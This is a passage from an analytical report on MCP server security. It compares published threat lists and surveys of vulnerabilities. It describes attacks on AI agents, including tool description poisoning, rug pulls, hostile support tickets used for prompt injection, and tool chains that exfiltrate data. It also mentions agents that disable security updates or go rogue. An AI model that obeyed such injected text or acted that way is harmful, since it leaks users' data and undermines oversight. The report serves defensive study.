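A server's use can change even when its code does not. The NSA gives the example of a simple weather server that someone deploys without restrictions and later repurposes to process sensitive information about users at a location. The code might pass the same inspection again, but the original approver never considered the risks of it handling personal data. Requiring new approval after a change would help only if new uses counted as changes.

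### How common the flaws are

Estimates of the share of MCP servers with security flaws range from 7.2% to about two-thirds, depending on how researchers chose the servers and what they counted. Hasan and colleagues used a conventional code scanner. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, had a language model flag possible flaws and filtered them with fixed rules. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) reports another analysis of source code, and Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes a search by AI agents. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested live servers on the internet.

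| Survey | Sample | Method | Findings | Confirmation by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 open-source servers, from 1,899 collected in March 2025; 73 of them for tool poisoning | A general code scanner, plus a scanner that reads tool descriptions | Vulnerabilities in 42 servers (7.2%); possible tool poisoning in 5.5% of the smaller sample | Reviewers checked the categories of 25 vulnerabilities, not whether attackers could exploit them |
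| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected April to July 2025 | A language model and rule-based checks on source code | 27,123 reports of possible flaws | 124 of 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers |
| *My Credentials, Please* | 4,292 open-source servers, from 21,097 listings | Static analysis, which examines code without running it | Potential vulnerabilities in 2,818 servers | The figure counts potential vulnerabilities |
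| Trend Micro | About 19,000 servers | AI agents reading source code | 17,558 possible vulnerabilities | Reviewers examined 438, which another AI agent had selected from a random 2,287 |
| Padilla | 414 of 640 live servers found in July 2026 | Automated tests of running servers | 68 reportable vulnerabilities; no OAuth login on 91.8% of servers | Padilla triaged findings before disclosure; 19 are public |

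The abstract of Hasan and colleagues' study of open-source servers describes an evaluation of 1,899 servers, but the researchers ran the code scanner on only 583, after removing the less popular projects. The 5.5% figure for tool poisoning represents four servers out of 73, a sample too small for a precise estimate. The most common vulnerability was exposed credentials, such as access keys that developers had left in their code.

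The 2,818 servers that *My Credentials, Please* flagged are 66% of those analysed but only 13.4% of the full catalogue, most of which the researchers did not analyse. They say their results apply to open-source servers that people can run locally, not to all MCP servers.

Zha and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that automated reports can correspond to real flaws, because analysts reproduced the predicted effects on isolated machines. They confirmed 83% of the sampled reports, but this rate cannot be applied to all 27,123. Nearly a third of the reports about combinations of tools came from servers with at least 50 tools, and the confirmed sample had no combination reports from servers that large. The researchers say the total does not measure how common vulnerabilities are. It also counts reports rather than servers, and the code is from 2025.

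The same study shows that results depend heavily on the detection method, so a clean result from one scanner is weak evidence that a server is safe. On the same 100 servers, analysts confirmed 27 of 141 reports from Semgrep, a conventional scanner, and 70 of 191 from a scanner made by the Chinese company Tencent. A Cisco scanner produced only two reports, both wrong. The study's own system also missed real flaws. When the researchers removed some of its filters, it produced far more false reports, but analysts also confirmed another 44 findings.

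Trend Micro's results suggest that unchecked AI reports are unreliable. The company drew a random sample after a second AI agent had removed obvious errors. A third agent, using a different model, kept only 19% of that sample for people to review.

Padilla's figure for missing logins may include servers that don't need OAuth, the standard MCP uses for authorization, such as those that give out public weather data. The lack of access controls is more worrying for the 687 tools Padilla found that could run system commands. Padilla also found that 41.6% of 464 servers had disappeared within three days, and interprets this as a sign of rapid deployment without security review. But some may have been experiments, and at least a few critically flawed servers disappeared because someone had fixed them or shut them down.

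### What changes when a model makes the call

The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, because agents are still IT systems. The NSA, which co-wrote that advice, says in its MCP guidance that established defences do not adequately address some of the risks. The two positions are compatible because they apply to different threats.

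Most of the software flaws are familiar. Three of the four kinds of confirmed finding highlighted in Padilla's paper are flaws that web developers have dealt with for years: SQL injection, server-side request forgery and path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder). Padilla nonetheless describes MCP's vulnerabilities as native to its design. Hasan and colleagues matched all eight of their vulnerability types to existing entries in the CWE catalogue, though they say that only three overlap with those of traditional software.

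Conventional security has remedies for these flaws, as well as for stolen tokens and altered packages. Developers can check inputs and issue short-lived tokens, and companies can install patches and verify packages before using them. The main difficulty is getting them to do so. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy based on where each defence belongs, found that the defences proposed for MCP leave gaps in registries, clients, network connections and the software supply chain.

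A model can, however, change who can exploit an ordinary flaw. The support company's records server runs locally, so previously only the company's own software would have sent it requests. Now the assistant chooses the values in those requests after reading customers' tickets, so a customer may be able to exploit a flaw that once seemed minor because outsiders could not reach the server.

Excessive permissions are more dangerous when held by an agent than by a careful employee. An employee who can open too many files will usually ignore most of them and may question an odd request to send one to a stranger, but an agent may use any permission it has if the text in its context leads it to. The old advice to remove unused permissions therefore matters more for agents.

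The connections between an agent's tools may not appear in the code, which is the biggest change for people who inspect software. Conventional analysis follows data between functions through the calls that programmers wrote, but an agent's model decides which tool to use next during a task. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 flaws that involved a sequence of tools on the same server. None of the harmful effects occurred when they tried the last tool in each sequence alone.

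In one of their cases, a widely used server for controlling a web browser had separate tools for opening pages, clicking and uploading files. Each tool was normal for a browser, but together they could send a private file to an attacker's website. The vendor initially considered the report outside the project's security scope, but changed how the server handled uploads about two weeks later.

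## Choosing among the published threat lists

Someone recording the flaw in that browser server could reasonably call it a harmful combination of tools, a missing restriction on uploads or a data leak. Their choice will depend largely on which threat list they use. A threat list is any published set of named threat or risk categories, and a taxonomy is a threat list with a stated principle for separating the categories.

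Two of the main lists come from OWASP, an open community that publishes free security guidance: the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) calls "a clear starting point", and a draft Top 10 for MCP. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. NIST's AI 100-2 E2025 is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The Five Eyes agencies and the Coalition for Secure AI each include a list in their guidance, and researchers have produced the taxonomies MCP-38 and MCP-DPT.

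| List | Publisher and date | Size | Intended users | What an entry names | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP, December 2025 | 10 risks | Builders, defenders and decision-makers | A broad risk to agents | Expert contributions, public consultation and a review board |
| MCP Top 10 | OWASP, numbered 2025; still in beta in November 2026 | 10 risks | AI developers, machine learning engineers and security practitioners | A broad risk in MCP systems | Community drafting, feedback and pilot testing |
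| ATLAS | MITRE, since 2020; release 2026.05 dates from May 2026 | 16 tactics, 101 techniques | Defenders and testers | An attacker's method | Submissions based on research or incidents |
| AI 100-2 E2025 | NIST, March 2025 | A taxonomy with five dimensions, a glossary and an index | People who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI | An attack on machine learning | Research literature, with input from industry and academia |
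| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Six Five Eyes agencies, May 2026 | 5 risk categories | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | A source of risk | Joint drafting by the agencies |
| *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* | Coalition for Secure AI, January 2026 | 12 categories, 34 threats | People who secure, build or connect to MCP servers | A missing or failed control, with threats under it | Threat modelling by an industry working group |
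| MCP-38 | Shen and colleagues, March 2026 | 38 threats in 5 categories | Security practitioners | A threat to MCP systems | Analysis of the specification, then an evidence filter |
| MCP-DPT | Old Dominion University, April 2026 | 49 attacks in 6 layers | People deciding where to put defences | An attack and the layer that should stop it | Literature review |

A longer list does not necessarily cover more, because some authors divide threats more finely. For example, *MCP-DPT* counts credential theft and token theft separately, while Shen and colleagues combine them in one entry.

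### OWASP's two top tens

The agentic list applies to any agent, whether or not it uses MCP. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the list's co-leads, briefly defines each risk. The table condenses those definitions further.

| Code | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker uses text that the agent reads to change what it is trying to do |
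| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Loose limits on credentials or delegation give someone more access than they should have |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads a malicious or compromised tool, model, prompt or other outside component |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Crafted or poisoned input leads the agent to write or run unsafe code |
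| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker plants false or hostile content in the agent's memory, context or document store |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Poorly protected messages between agents let an attacker alter, replay or forge them |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault or attack spreads through connected agents and does more harm as it goes |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | An attacker uses people's trust in an agent to get them to approve something harmful |
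| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and acts like a malicious insider |

The codes in the OWASP list are more stable than the names. In the same set of slides, ASI01 appears as both "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Agent Behavior Hijack", and ASI06 as both "injection" and "poisoning". The slide on cascading failures also repeats the explanation of memory poisoning, apparently by mistake. Anyone citing the list should therefore give the code and check the definition in OWASP's own document.

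One incident can fit several of the ten risks. Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI01 with a variant of EchoLeak in which a hostile email changes the agent's task from summarising a thread to sending it out. An incident handler could just as well choose ASI02, because the agent leaks the thread through its normal ability to send mail.

According to OWASP's release statement (2025), the agentic list took more than a year and drew on over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies. A review board, with members from bodies such as NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, then evaluated it. The statement gives no formula for choosing or ordering the risks, so readers can't tell how much more serious the first risk is than the fifth, or which risks narrowly missed the top ten.

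OWASP's MCP list is narrower and less finished. Its ten risks are:

- exposed tokens and secrets (MCP01)
- permissions that grow over time (MCP02)
- tool poisoning (MCP03)
- supply chain attacks (MCP04)
- command injection (MCP05)
- prompt injection through content the model reads (MCP06)
- weak authentication and authorization (MCP07)
- missing logs (MCP08)
- shadow servers, which people run without their organisation's approval (MCP09)
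- context that leaks between tasks, users or agents (MCP10)

Some of these entries are conditions, such as missing logs, that an approver can check for before any attack. Others overlap. For example, OWASP's definition of tool poisoning includes compromised tool outputs as well as the tools themselves, so one tester might file a hostile support ticket under MCP03 and another under MCP06.

The list was still in the third of five planned phases in November 2026, but companies already use it. Microsoft has published a table showing how well its agent governance software covers each risk in version 0.1, and says it will update the table when OWASP finishes the list. An approver who receives such a table from a supplier should ask which version of the list it uses. The coverage ratings are also the supplier's own, and Microsoft tells organisations to carry out their own assessments with qualified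 auditors.

### Two catalogues of attacks

ATLAS is organized into tactics and techniques, like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as stealing credentials, and a technique is a way to achieve it. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, the catalogue began as a 2020 project between MITRE and Microsoft, and MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021. Fourteen of its 16 tactics come from ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

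Many of the ATLAS techniques for agents are recent. The September 2025 release had 66 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and added entries for poisoning an agent's memory and for sending data out through its tools. By May 2026, MITRE's data file (2026) had 101. Some of the agent techniques came from a matrix of attacks developed by Zenity, which sells security for agents. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) say a project involving companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so a record that cites it should include the release number.

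MITRE labels each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, and a "demonstrated" one has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic system. A "realized" technique is one an attacker has used in a real incident. These labels help a tester with limited time decide what to try first.

CyberDefenders describes all 57 of the catalogue's case studies as real attacks on real systems, but its main example is an exercise in which Microsoft staff attacked one of the company's own models. A board member would therefore be wrong to read 57 as the number of criminal break-ins.

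ATLAS works well for describing incidents because an investigator can record an attack as a sequence of techniques. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Defences against those techniques should interrupt more attacks than defences against others.

The NIST taxonomy covers machine learning in general. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage in a system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, according to its entry in an OECD policy database, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) took their terms from the research literature and added a glossary, hoping to establish a common language for later standards. NIST describes the guidelines as voluntary.

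The NIST document is useful to someone who needs an authoritative definition of "data poisoning" for a contract, or to a tester who must state what they assume an attacker knows. It is less useful for deciding whether to approve an MCP server. NIST published it in March 2025, shortly before Invariant Labs introduced the term "tool poisoning".

### Lists within official and industry guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies sort risks by where they come from. Privilege risks come from what an agent is allowed to do, and design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets it up. Behaviour risks come from the agent's own actions, while structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. Accountability risks arise when it is hard to tell what an agent did and who is responsible.

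The behaviour category includes harm that no attacker intended. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running disables security updates because they would require a restart. A list of only attacks would not naturally include this, although the missing updates could later help an attacker.

The agencies' list has only five categories, which makes it easy to explain to people outside security, but related attacks can fall into different categories. For example, prompt injection is listed as a behaviour risk and misleading tool descriptions as a structural risk, so a tester who wants to cover every threat carried in text would have to use both categories.

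The Coalition for Secure AI names most of its twelve categories after security failures, such as "Missing or Improper Access Control" and "Insufficient Logging, Monitoring, and Auditability". It maps each category to controls, so an approver worried about access control, for example, can go straight from that category to advice on delegation and permissions.

The paper also divides its threats into three tiers. Seven are specific to MCP, eight are known threats that take a different form in MCP, and 19 are conventional. That makes 34, fewer than the "almost forty" stated in the abstract. The tiers could help a security team decide which threats its existing procedures already cover, but the boundaries are debatable. The coalition counts identity spoofing and typosquatting as specific to MCP, though both are much older than MCP.

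Some threats on this list appear in more than one category. Shadow servers, for example, come under integrity, network isolation and supply chain. The numbering is also inconsistent. Number 8 is a confused deputy in one row of the main table and privilege escalation in another, so citing the threats by name is safer than citing them by number.

### MCP-38 and remedies

Shen and colleagues built MCP-38 in four phases. They first divided an MCP system into four surfaces: the user's interaction with the agent, the client, the protocol and the server. For each surface, they asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust, and what would result. This produced many possible threats, such as a server author changing a tool's description to mislead the model.

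In the second phase, the researchers compared these candidates with OWASP's lists for language model applications and for agents, and with ATT&CK. They also checked earlier MCP taxonomies and a benchmark with twelve kinds of attack. They merged candidates that had the same root cause and attack surface, and split those that worked differently or needed different remedies. They listed direct and indirect prompt injection separately because the two require different detection methods.

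In the third phase, the researchers kept a candidate only if they found documented evidence that someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or in practice. They accepted four kinds of evidence: the CVE catalogue, security advisories, researchers' demonstrations and reports from public directories of MCP servers. In the fourth phase, they sorted the remaining 38 threats into five categories, mainly by remedy.

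| Category | Examples | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| I. Semantic manipulation and poisoning | Tool description poisoning, preference manipulation | Check and clean the tool's name, description and schema |
| II. Prompt injection and boundary breaking | Indirect prompt injection, harmful chains of tools | Isolate retrieved content in the host |
| III. Identity, trust and supply chain | Rug pulls, shadow servers | Verify servers and sign tool definitions |
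| IV. Access control and logic drift | Excessive permissions, approval fatigue | Enforce policies while the agent runs |
| V. Data exfiltration and resource abuse | Leaks through tool output, runaway costs | Monitor data flows and set quotas |

Grouping threats by remedy helps a company see which ones a single investment might reduce. A company that can only afford to check tool descriptions this year can use category I to see roughly which threats that would reduce, and the other four categories to see which would remain.

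The researchers do not always follow their own rule. Their description of category III includes server-side request forgery, which developers prevent through secure coding, but their main table puts it in category II. The table also puts command injection in category II, although the stated remedy for that category is isolating retrieved content, not checking inputs. The advice for each threat is therefore a more reliable guide than its category.

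Shen and colleagues also used MCP-38 to compare five security tools. They report that the tools together cover at most 18 of the 38 threats, but their results table lists only ten different ones. None of the tools covered indirect prompt injection.

### MCP-DPT and responsibility

Several organisations may own parts of an MCP system, so knowing how an attack works does not settle who should stop it. *MCP-DPT* therefore assigns each of 49 attacks from earlier studies to one of six layers: the host (13 attacks), client (11), model provider (9), server (6), registry and supply chain (6), and network (4).

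Each attack has a primary and a secondary layer of defence. The primary layer is the earliest point at which someone has enough authority and information to prevent the attack. The secondary layer limits the damage if the primary layer fails. The layers were chosen based on who owns and controls them, not on how often attacks happen or succeed.

One example is a rug pull, in which a server changes after it is installed. The registry, a directory that distributes servers, is the first layer because it can check a server before anyone installs it. The host is the second layer because it can still observe what the server does after the change.

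The taxonomy is useful when a company and its supplier each assume that the other is dealing with a threat. But the party it assigns a threat to may not be the one that can best address it. It gives the model provider the main responsibility for prompt injection, although current models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. The support company would be unwise to wait for its model provider to solve this when it could limit the assistant's permissions itself. The taxonomy also places memory poisoning in the model provider's layer, even though a host or another application often stores the notes.

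*MCP-DPT* also compares its attacks with 13 defence products and research systems. A defence counts as covering an attack if its position and design should let it detect, block or limit that attack. The researchers did not measure whether it succeeds. ToolHive, which manages MCP servers, has 100% coverage of the registry layer by this measure, but it may not stop every registry attack. The paper's text says that only one product covers any network attacks, but its table of percentages shows three. A company could use the comparison to draw up a shortlist, but would still need to test the products.

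### One incident under different lists

Suppose the scheduling supplier's server changes the description of its booking tool, and the support assistant then mails customers' details to an outside address. In OWASP's agentic list, this is mainly a supply chain vulnerability (ASI04). From that label, a manager can tell that the incident belongs to a widely recognised group of risks, but not what failed. An investigator using ATLAS would record the incident as a series of steps, ending with data leaving through one of the agent's tools.

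MCP-38 classifies the change as a rug pull, the hostile text as tool description poisoning and the mailing as data exfiltration. These threats belong to three categories, so the company would have three remedies to consider. The Coalition for Secure AI's paper treats the poisoned description as a failure to separate data from control, and recommends filtering and isolation. The Five Eyes agencies would class the poisoned description as a structural risk because it arises from the agent's connection to a third party's tool.

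MCP-DPT recommends that the registry stop the change first, with the host as a backup. But if the support company connected to the supplier's server without using a registry, the host is the first defence.

| Sorting principle | Main example | What it helps someone decide | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | OWASP's top tens | Which risks to discuss first | Risks just outside the top ten, and differences between organisations |
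| The attacker's method | ATLAS | What to test, and where to interrupt an attack | Accidents, and who should fix the weakness |
| The attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge | NIST AI 100-2 E2025 | What kind of attacker to assume | Which tool or setting needs attention |
| The source of the risk | Five Eyes guidance | Which part of an agent project needs review | The exact mechanism |
| Protocol element | First phase of MCP-38 | Which parts of MCP to examine | Threats that arise outside the protocol |
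| Remedy | MCP-38's categories and the Coalition for Secure AI's controls | Which control to buy or build | Attacks that need several remedies |
| Responsible party | MCP-DPT | Who should act first | Whether that party can or will act |

### How complete the lists are

MCP-38 makes the strongest claim to completeness. Shen and colleagues say they examined every feature defined in the MCP specification to see whether it could be attacked. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses in the protocol, but an agent also has parts the protocol does not govern, such as its memory. MCP-38 has no separate entry for memory poisoning, and instead gives it as an example of "agent logic drift", in which an agent gradually moves away from its original goals. A false client address in the support assistant's notes fits that description poorly, because the assistant is still trying to do what staff asked.

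The claim that earlier lists miss these threats also depends on which lists Shen and colleagues chose. They conclude that ATT&CK cannot express attacks that work through a model's reading of text, but their formal comparison does not include ATLAS, which MITRE created for attacks on AI. By September 2025, ATLAS already had entries for poisoned agent memory and leaks through agents' tools. "Novel" in MCP-38 therefore means new relative to the sources the researchers checked.

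*MCP-DPT* compares itself with six earlier studies and meets four criteria that none of them meet. These include assigning responsibility and naming primary and secondary defences, which it was designed to do. The comparison supports its claim to offer something new, but it is not evidence that the taxonomy covers more threats.

More generally, MCP-38's evidence filter saves testers time by removing speculation, but it also removes any real threat that nobody has yet demonstrated. An attack that builds up across sessions, which the benchmarks in Chu's survey do not measure, could fail the filter only because researchers had not looked for it. Shen and colleagues do not list the candidates they removed or say how many there were, so an approver cannot review what is missing.

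The filter may also be looser than it sounds. The main table cites OWASP's agentic list, rather than a recorded attack, as the source for approval fatigue. The paper's references for insecure communication channels include a vulnerability from 2007, 17 years before MCP existed. These threats may well be real, but a threat's inclusion in MCP-38 does not prove that anyone has carried out the attack on an MCP system.

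The maturity labels in MITRE's ATLAS handle uncertain threats better, because readers can see which techniques have worked only in research and decide whether to include them. But ATLAS still requires that a technique has been demonstrated in some way, so neither list suits a team trying to anticipate entirely new attacks. Such a team may find the questions Shen and colleagues asked in their first phase more useful than the finished list.

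OWASP's agentic list relies more on expert judgement, so it matters who the experts were. Many of the companies that support the list sell protection for agents. In comments published with OWASP's release statement, HUMAN and Lasso Security praise the list while promoting their own products or services. This does not show that suppliers distorted it, and Sotiropoulos says the consultation also included banks, Airbus and public bodies, which have reasons to want an accurate list. But most small companies cannot spare people for this work, and their priorities may differ. For example, ASI07 and ASI08 mainly concern systems with several agents, so the support company, which has one assistant, could reasonably rank both low.

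The lists are also less independent than their different publishers suggest. Sotiropoulos names Apostol Vassilev, the first author of NIST's taxonomy, as a member of OWASP's review board. The board also includes the chief technology officer of Zenity, which contributed techniques to ATLAS, and a board member of the Coalition for Secure AI. Sharing experts probably makes the terms more consistent, but a threat's appearance in four lists should not count as four separate judgements of its importance.

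### Matching a list to a purpose

A company can use different lists for different jobs, provided that each record includes the list's name, version and code. Codes from different lists are easy to confuse. MCP-03 in MCP-38 is session hijacking and replay attacks, MCP03 in OWASP's list is tool poisoning, and MCP-T3 in the Coalition for Secure AI's paper is a failure to check inputs. OWASP also renumbered its list for language model applications in 2026, so an old code may now refer to a different risk.

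| Purpose | List to start with | Reasons | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a tool or server | Coalition for Secure AI's paper | It covers MCP servers specifically and connects each category to controls that an approver can ask for | MCP-DPT, if it is unclear whether the company or the supplier should provide a control |
| Testing an agent | MCP-38 | Its entries are narrow enough to suggest separate tests, and each describes how the threat could arise | ATLAS, whose maturity labels help testers set priorities |
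| Reporting an incident | ATLAS | Investigators can record an attack step by step and compare it with earlier cases | The Five Eyes categories, for harm caused without an attacker |
| Reporting to a board | OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Its ten broad risks are easier for non-specialists to follow than a technical catalogue | The company's own estimates of likelihood and harm, because OWASP's order may not match its situation |

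## Matching terms between lists

A company that tests its agent with MCP-38, records incidents in ATLAS and reports to its board with OWASP's top ten needs to translate between the three threat lists. The usual tool is a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one list to those of another. With a good crosswalk, an incident handler can reuse a tester's label without classifying the same event again.

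### How to make a crosswalk

A reviewer reads the definition of each entry in the first list and looks for entries in the second list that cover any of the same events. The names are only a starting point, because different publishers often use the same name for different things. For each pair, the reviewer then looks for an event that fits the first entry but not the second, and for one that fits the second but not the first. The result is one of four relations: the entries cover the same events, the first is broader, the second is broader, or they partly overlap.

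| Does any event fit only the first entry? | Does any event fit only the second? | Relation of the first to the second | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Same | The support company's label "instructions in a tool's description" and MCP-38's tool description poisoning |
| Yes | No | Broader | Prompt injection in OWASP's list for language model applications, which can be direct or indirect, and MCP-38's indirect prompt injection |
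| No | Yes | Narrower | The previous pair in the opposite order |
| Yes | Yes | Overlapping | "Rogue agents" in OWASP's agentic list and in the Five Eyes guidance |

If no term in the second list covers any of the same events as a term in the first, the reviewer should write "no match", because an empty cell could also mean that nobody checked. The crosswalk should give the version of each list and the events the reviewer used to decide each answer, so that someone who disagrees can argue about a particular event.

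The relation between two entries determines whether a company must reread its old reports before moving them from one entry to the other. It can move reports from a narrower entry to a broader one without rereading them. Someone has to reread each report to move it from a broader entry to a narrower one, or between overlapping entries.

The same limit applies to chains of crosswalks. If entry A is narrower than entry B, and B is narrower than entry C, then A is narrower than C. But if B only overlaps with C, A and C may have nothing in common.

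### What "maps to" leaves out

Many published crosswalks do not record how the matched terms relate. When Shen and colleagues built MCP-38, they judged whether existing frameworks covered each candidate threat fully, partially or not at all, but their published crosswalk to OWASP's lists gives only the matching codes.

One row of the table matches OWASP's "rogue agents" with two MCP-38 threats: an agent that drifts from its goals, and a lack of records of what agents do. A drifting agent could be a kind of rogue agent, but a lack of records only makes a rogue agent harder to detect. None of the four relations fits the match between rogue agents and missing records, yet the table shows it the same way as any other match.

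Shen and colleagues describe full schema poisoning, in which the instructions are in other parts of a tool's schema, as an extension of tool description poisoning. But their crosswalk also puts these two related attacks in different OWASP categories, with description poisoning under supply chain (ASI04) and schema poisoning under memory and context poisoning (ASI06). If an attacker moved the same sentence from a tool's description to a parameter's title, a company that relied on the crosswalk would report a different OWASP risk, which could distort its statistics.

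A simple way to check a crosswalk is to follow it in one direction and then back. MCP-38's rug pull maps to ASI04, which maps back to ten MCP-38 threats. One of them is tool manifest reconnaissance, in which an attacker reads a server's tool list to learn what the server can do. Unlike a rug pull, this involves no change after approval, and the server may be entirely honest. If the crosswalk had marked both threats as narrower than ASI04, readers would know not to treat them as equivalent.

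Publishers can also match the same case to different terms. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists the GitHub demonstration as an example of ASI04. Shen and colleagues use it as evidence for indirect prompt injection, harmful tool chains and data exfiltration, which their crosswalk maps to ASI01, ASI02 and ASI06 but not to ASI04. The MCP-38 mapping seems closer to what happened, because the researchers who ran the demonstration had not tampered with any component.

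ATLAS has a similar gap in its links to ATT&CK. In the ATLAS data file, MITRE links one tactic to its ATT&CK counterpart with an identifier and a web address, but does not state whether the two definitions have the same scope. This probably matters little for tactics, most of which come from ATT&CK. It would matter more for techniques, which are narrower and differ more between AI systems and ordinary software.

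### The changed scheduling server in six lists

Suppose again that the scheduling server changes its booking tool's description after the support company has approved it, and the assistant then mails customers' data to an outside address. A reviewer can classify the change, the instructions in the new description and the mailing separately.

The table below uses the lists already introduced and a taxonomy of 23 attacks in seven categories from *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026). The words in brackets compare an entry with "rug pull", which here means any change after approval that makes a tool or server harmful.

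| List | The change after approval | The instructions in the description | The mailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic list | ASI04, supply chain vulnerabilities (broader) | ASI01, agent goal hijack | ASI02, tool misuse |
| OWASP's draft MCP list | No clear entry; MCP04 concerns compromised dependencies | MCP03, tool poisoning | No entry of its own |
| ATLAS | AML.T0109, AI supply chain rug pull (overlapping), or AML.T0110, AI agent tool poisoning (overlapping) | AML.T0110 | The technique for sending data out through an agent's tools |
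| MCP-38 | MCP-16, rug pull (same) | MCP-10, tool description poisoning, and MCP-14, cross-server tool shadowing | MCP-24, data exfiltration via tool output |
| Acharya and Gupta's taxonomy | TV5, post-approval mutation (narrower) | TV1, description injection | TV12, capability chaining |
| Five Eyes guidance | Structural risk from third-party components (broader) | Structural risk from tool use | Accountability risk, which includes tools that leak data unnoticed |

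Shen and colleagues observe that a rug pull falls into several OWASP agentic categories without matching any one precisely, which makes the OWASP list less useful to MCP engineers. Elsewhere, they map the rug pull to ASI04 alone and also say it has no OWASP equivalent. All three statements could be true if the crosswalk recorded how the terms relate. ASI04 is a broader category that contains the rug pull, no OWASP category is equivalent to it, and the rest of the incident belongs under other codes.

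ATLAS and MCP-38 both have an entry for rug pulls, but they define the term differently. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes an adversary who publishes a legitimate component, waits for people to adopt it and then releases a malicious update. This entry is broader than MCP-38's because the component can be a model or a dataset as well as a tool, but narrower because the adversary has to be the publisher, whereas in one of Shen and colleagues' examples, an attacker takes over an honest developer's account six months after a calculator server passed review.

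That calculator would fit MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* better, which covers compromising harmless tools that an agent already uses. To choose between the two ATLAS techniques, the support company would have to know whether its supplier planned the change or was itself a victim, and an incident handler is unlikely to know this on the first day. The handler could record MCP-38's rug pull immediately and add the ATLAS technique when the supplier's role is clear.

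Acharya and Gupta's entry, "post-approval mutation", is narrower for another reason. They list separately a return to an older, flawed version and a tool that gains power gradually over several sessions. A company that moved all its rug pulls into "post-approval mutation" would therefore misfile some of them.

Shen and colleagues object more strongly to ATT&CK. They argue that it describes actions on a computer system, such as opening a file or a network connection, and cannot express an attack that works through a model's reading of text. To record tool description poisoning in ATT&CK, an investigator would have to use T1195, the technique for supply chain compromise, "even though the mechanism is entirely different".

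The objection is fair for anyone who would act on the label. An investigator who sees only T1195 may look for a tampered software package and find the booking tool's code unchanged. But the label isn't false, because the harmful text came from a supplier. The support company's security team may also need the label if its other records use ATT&CK. A crosswalk could list T1195 as overlapping and note that the change was in the tool's description. The team can use ATLAS for a closer match.

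### What counts as tool poisoning

Publishers disagree mainly over whether "tool poisoning" includes the results a tool returns. Invariant Labs, which introduced the term, applied it to instructions in a tool's description. Later publishers widened it to different degrees.

| Publisher and term | Instructions in the tool's metadata | Results altered by a compromised tool | Hostile text that an honest tool retrieves |
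|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs, tool poisoning | Yes | No | No |
| Shen and colleagues, tool description poisoning | Yes, in the description; the rest of the schema has its own entry | No | No; separate entries |
| OWASP, MCP03 | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Acharya and Gupta, tool poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE, AI agent tool poisoning | Yes | Yes | No; separate entry |

Sources define tool poisoning differently. Suppose a support assistant uses a correctly working ticket tool to read a customer's ticket that contains hostile instructions. Invariant Labs would not call this tool poisoning, but Acharya and Gupta would, because they include any tool result with hostile instructions in it. MITRE has a separate technique for such cases, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, which covers content that an adversary places where an agent's tool will retrieve it, including content that is merely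 false.

OWASP's definition refers to an adversary who compromises tools, plugins "or their outputs". A reviewer could argue either that a hostile ticket compromises the ticket tool's output, or that the output isn't compromised because the tool returned exactly what it should have. OWASP could settle this by adding one sentence to the definition.

Entries can overlap even within one publisher's list. Acharya and Gupta have separate entries for instructions in descriptions and instructions in return values, both under tool poisoning. Under context manipulation, they also list "prompt injection via tool", which they define as malicious content in descriptions or return values. Every event that fits either of the first two entries therefore seems to fit the third. In MCP-38, one of the scenarios for tool description poisoning is titled "Full Schema Poisoning", which is also the name of the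 next threat on the list.

The narrow definition of tool poisoning suits an approver, who can read a tool's description before connecting a server but cannot read future tickets. The wide definition suits a manager who wants a single figure for all attacks that reach the model through tools. Buyers can be misled when a supplier says its product stops tool poisoning without specifying the definition. The support company, for example, could buy a scanner for tool descriptions and believe it also checks tickets.

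### Shadowing and name collision

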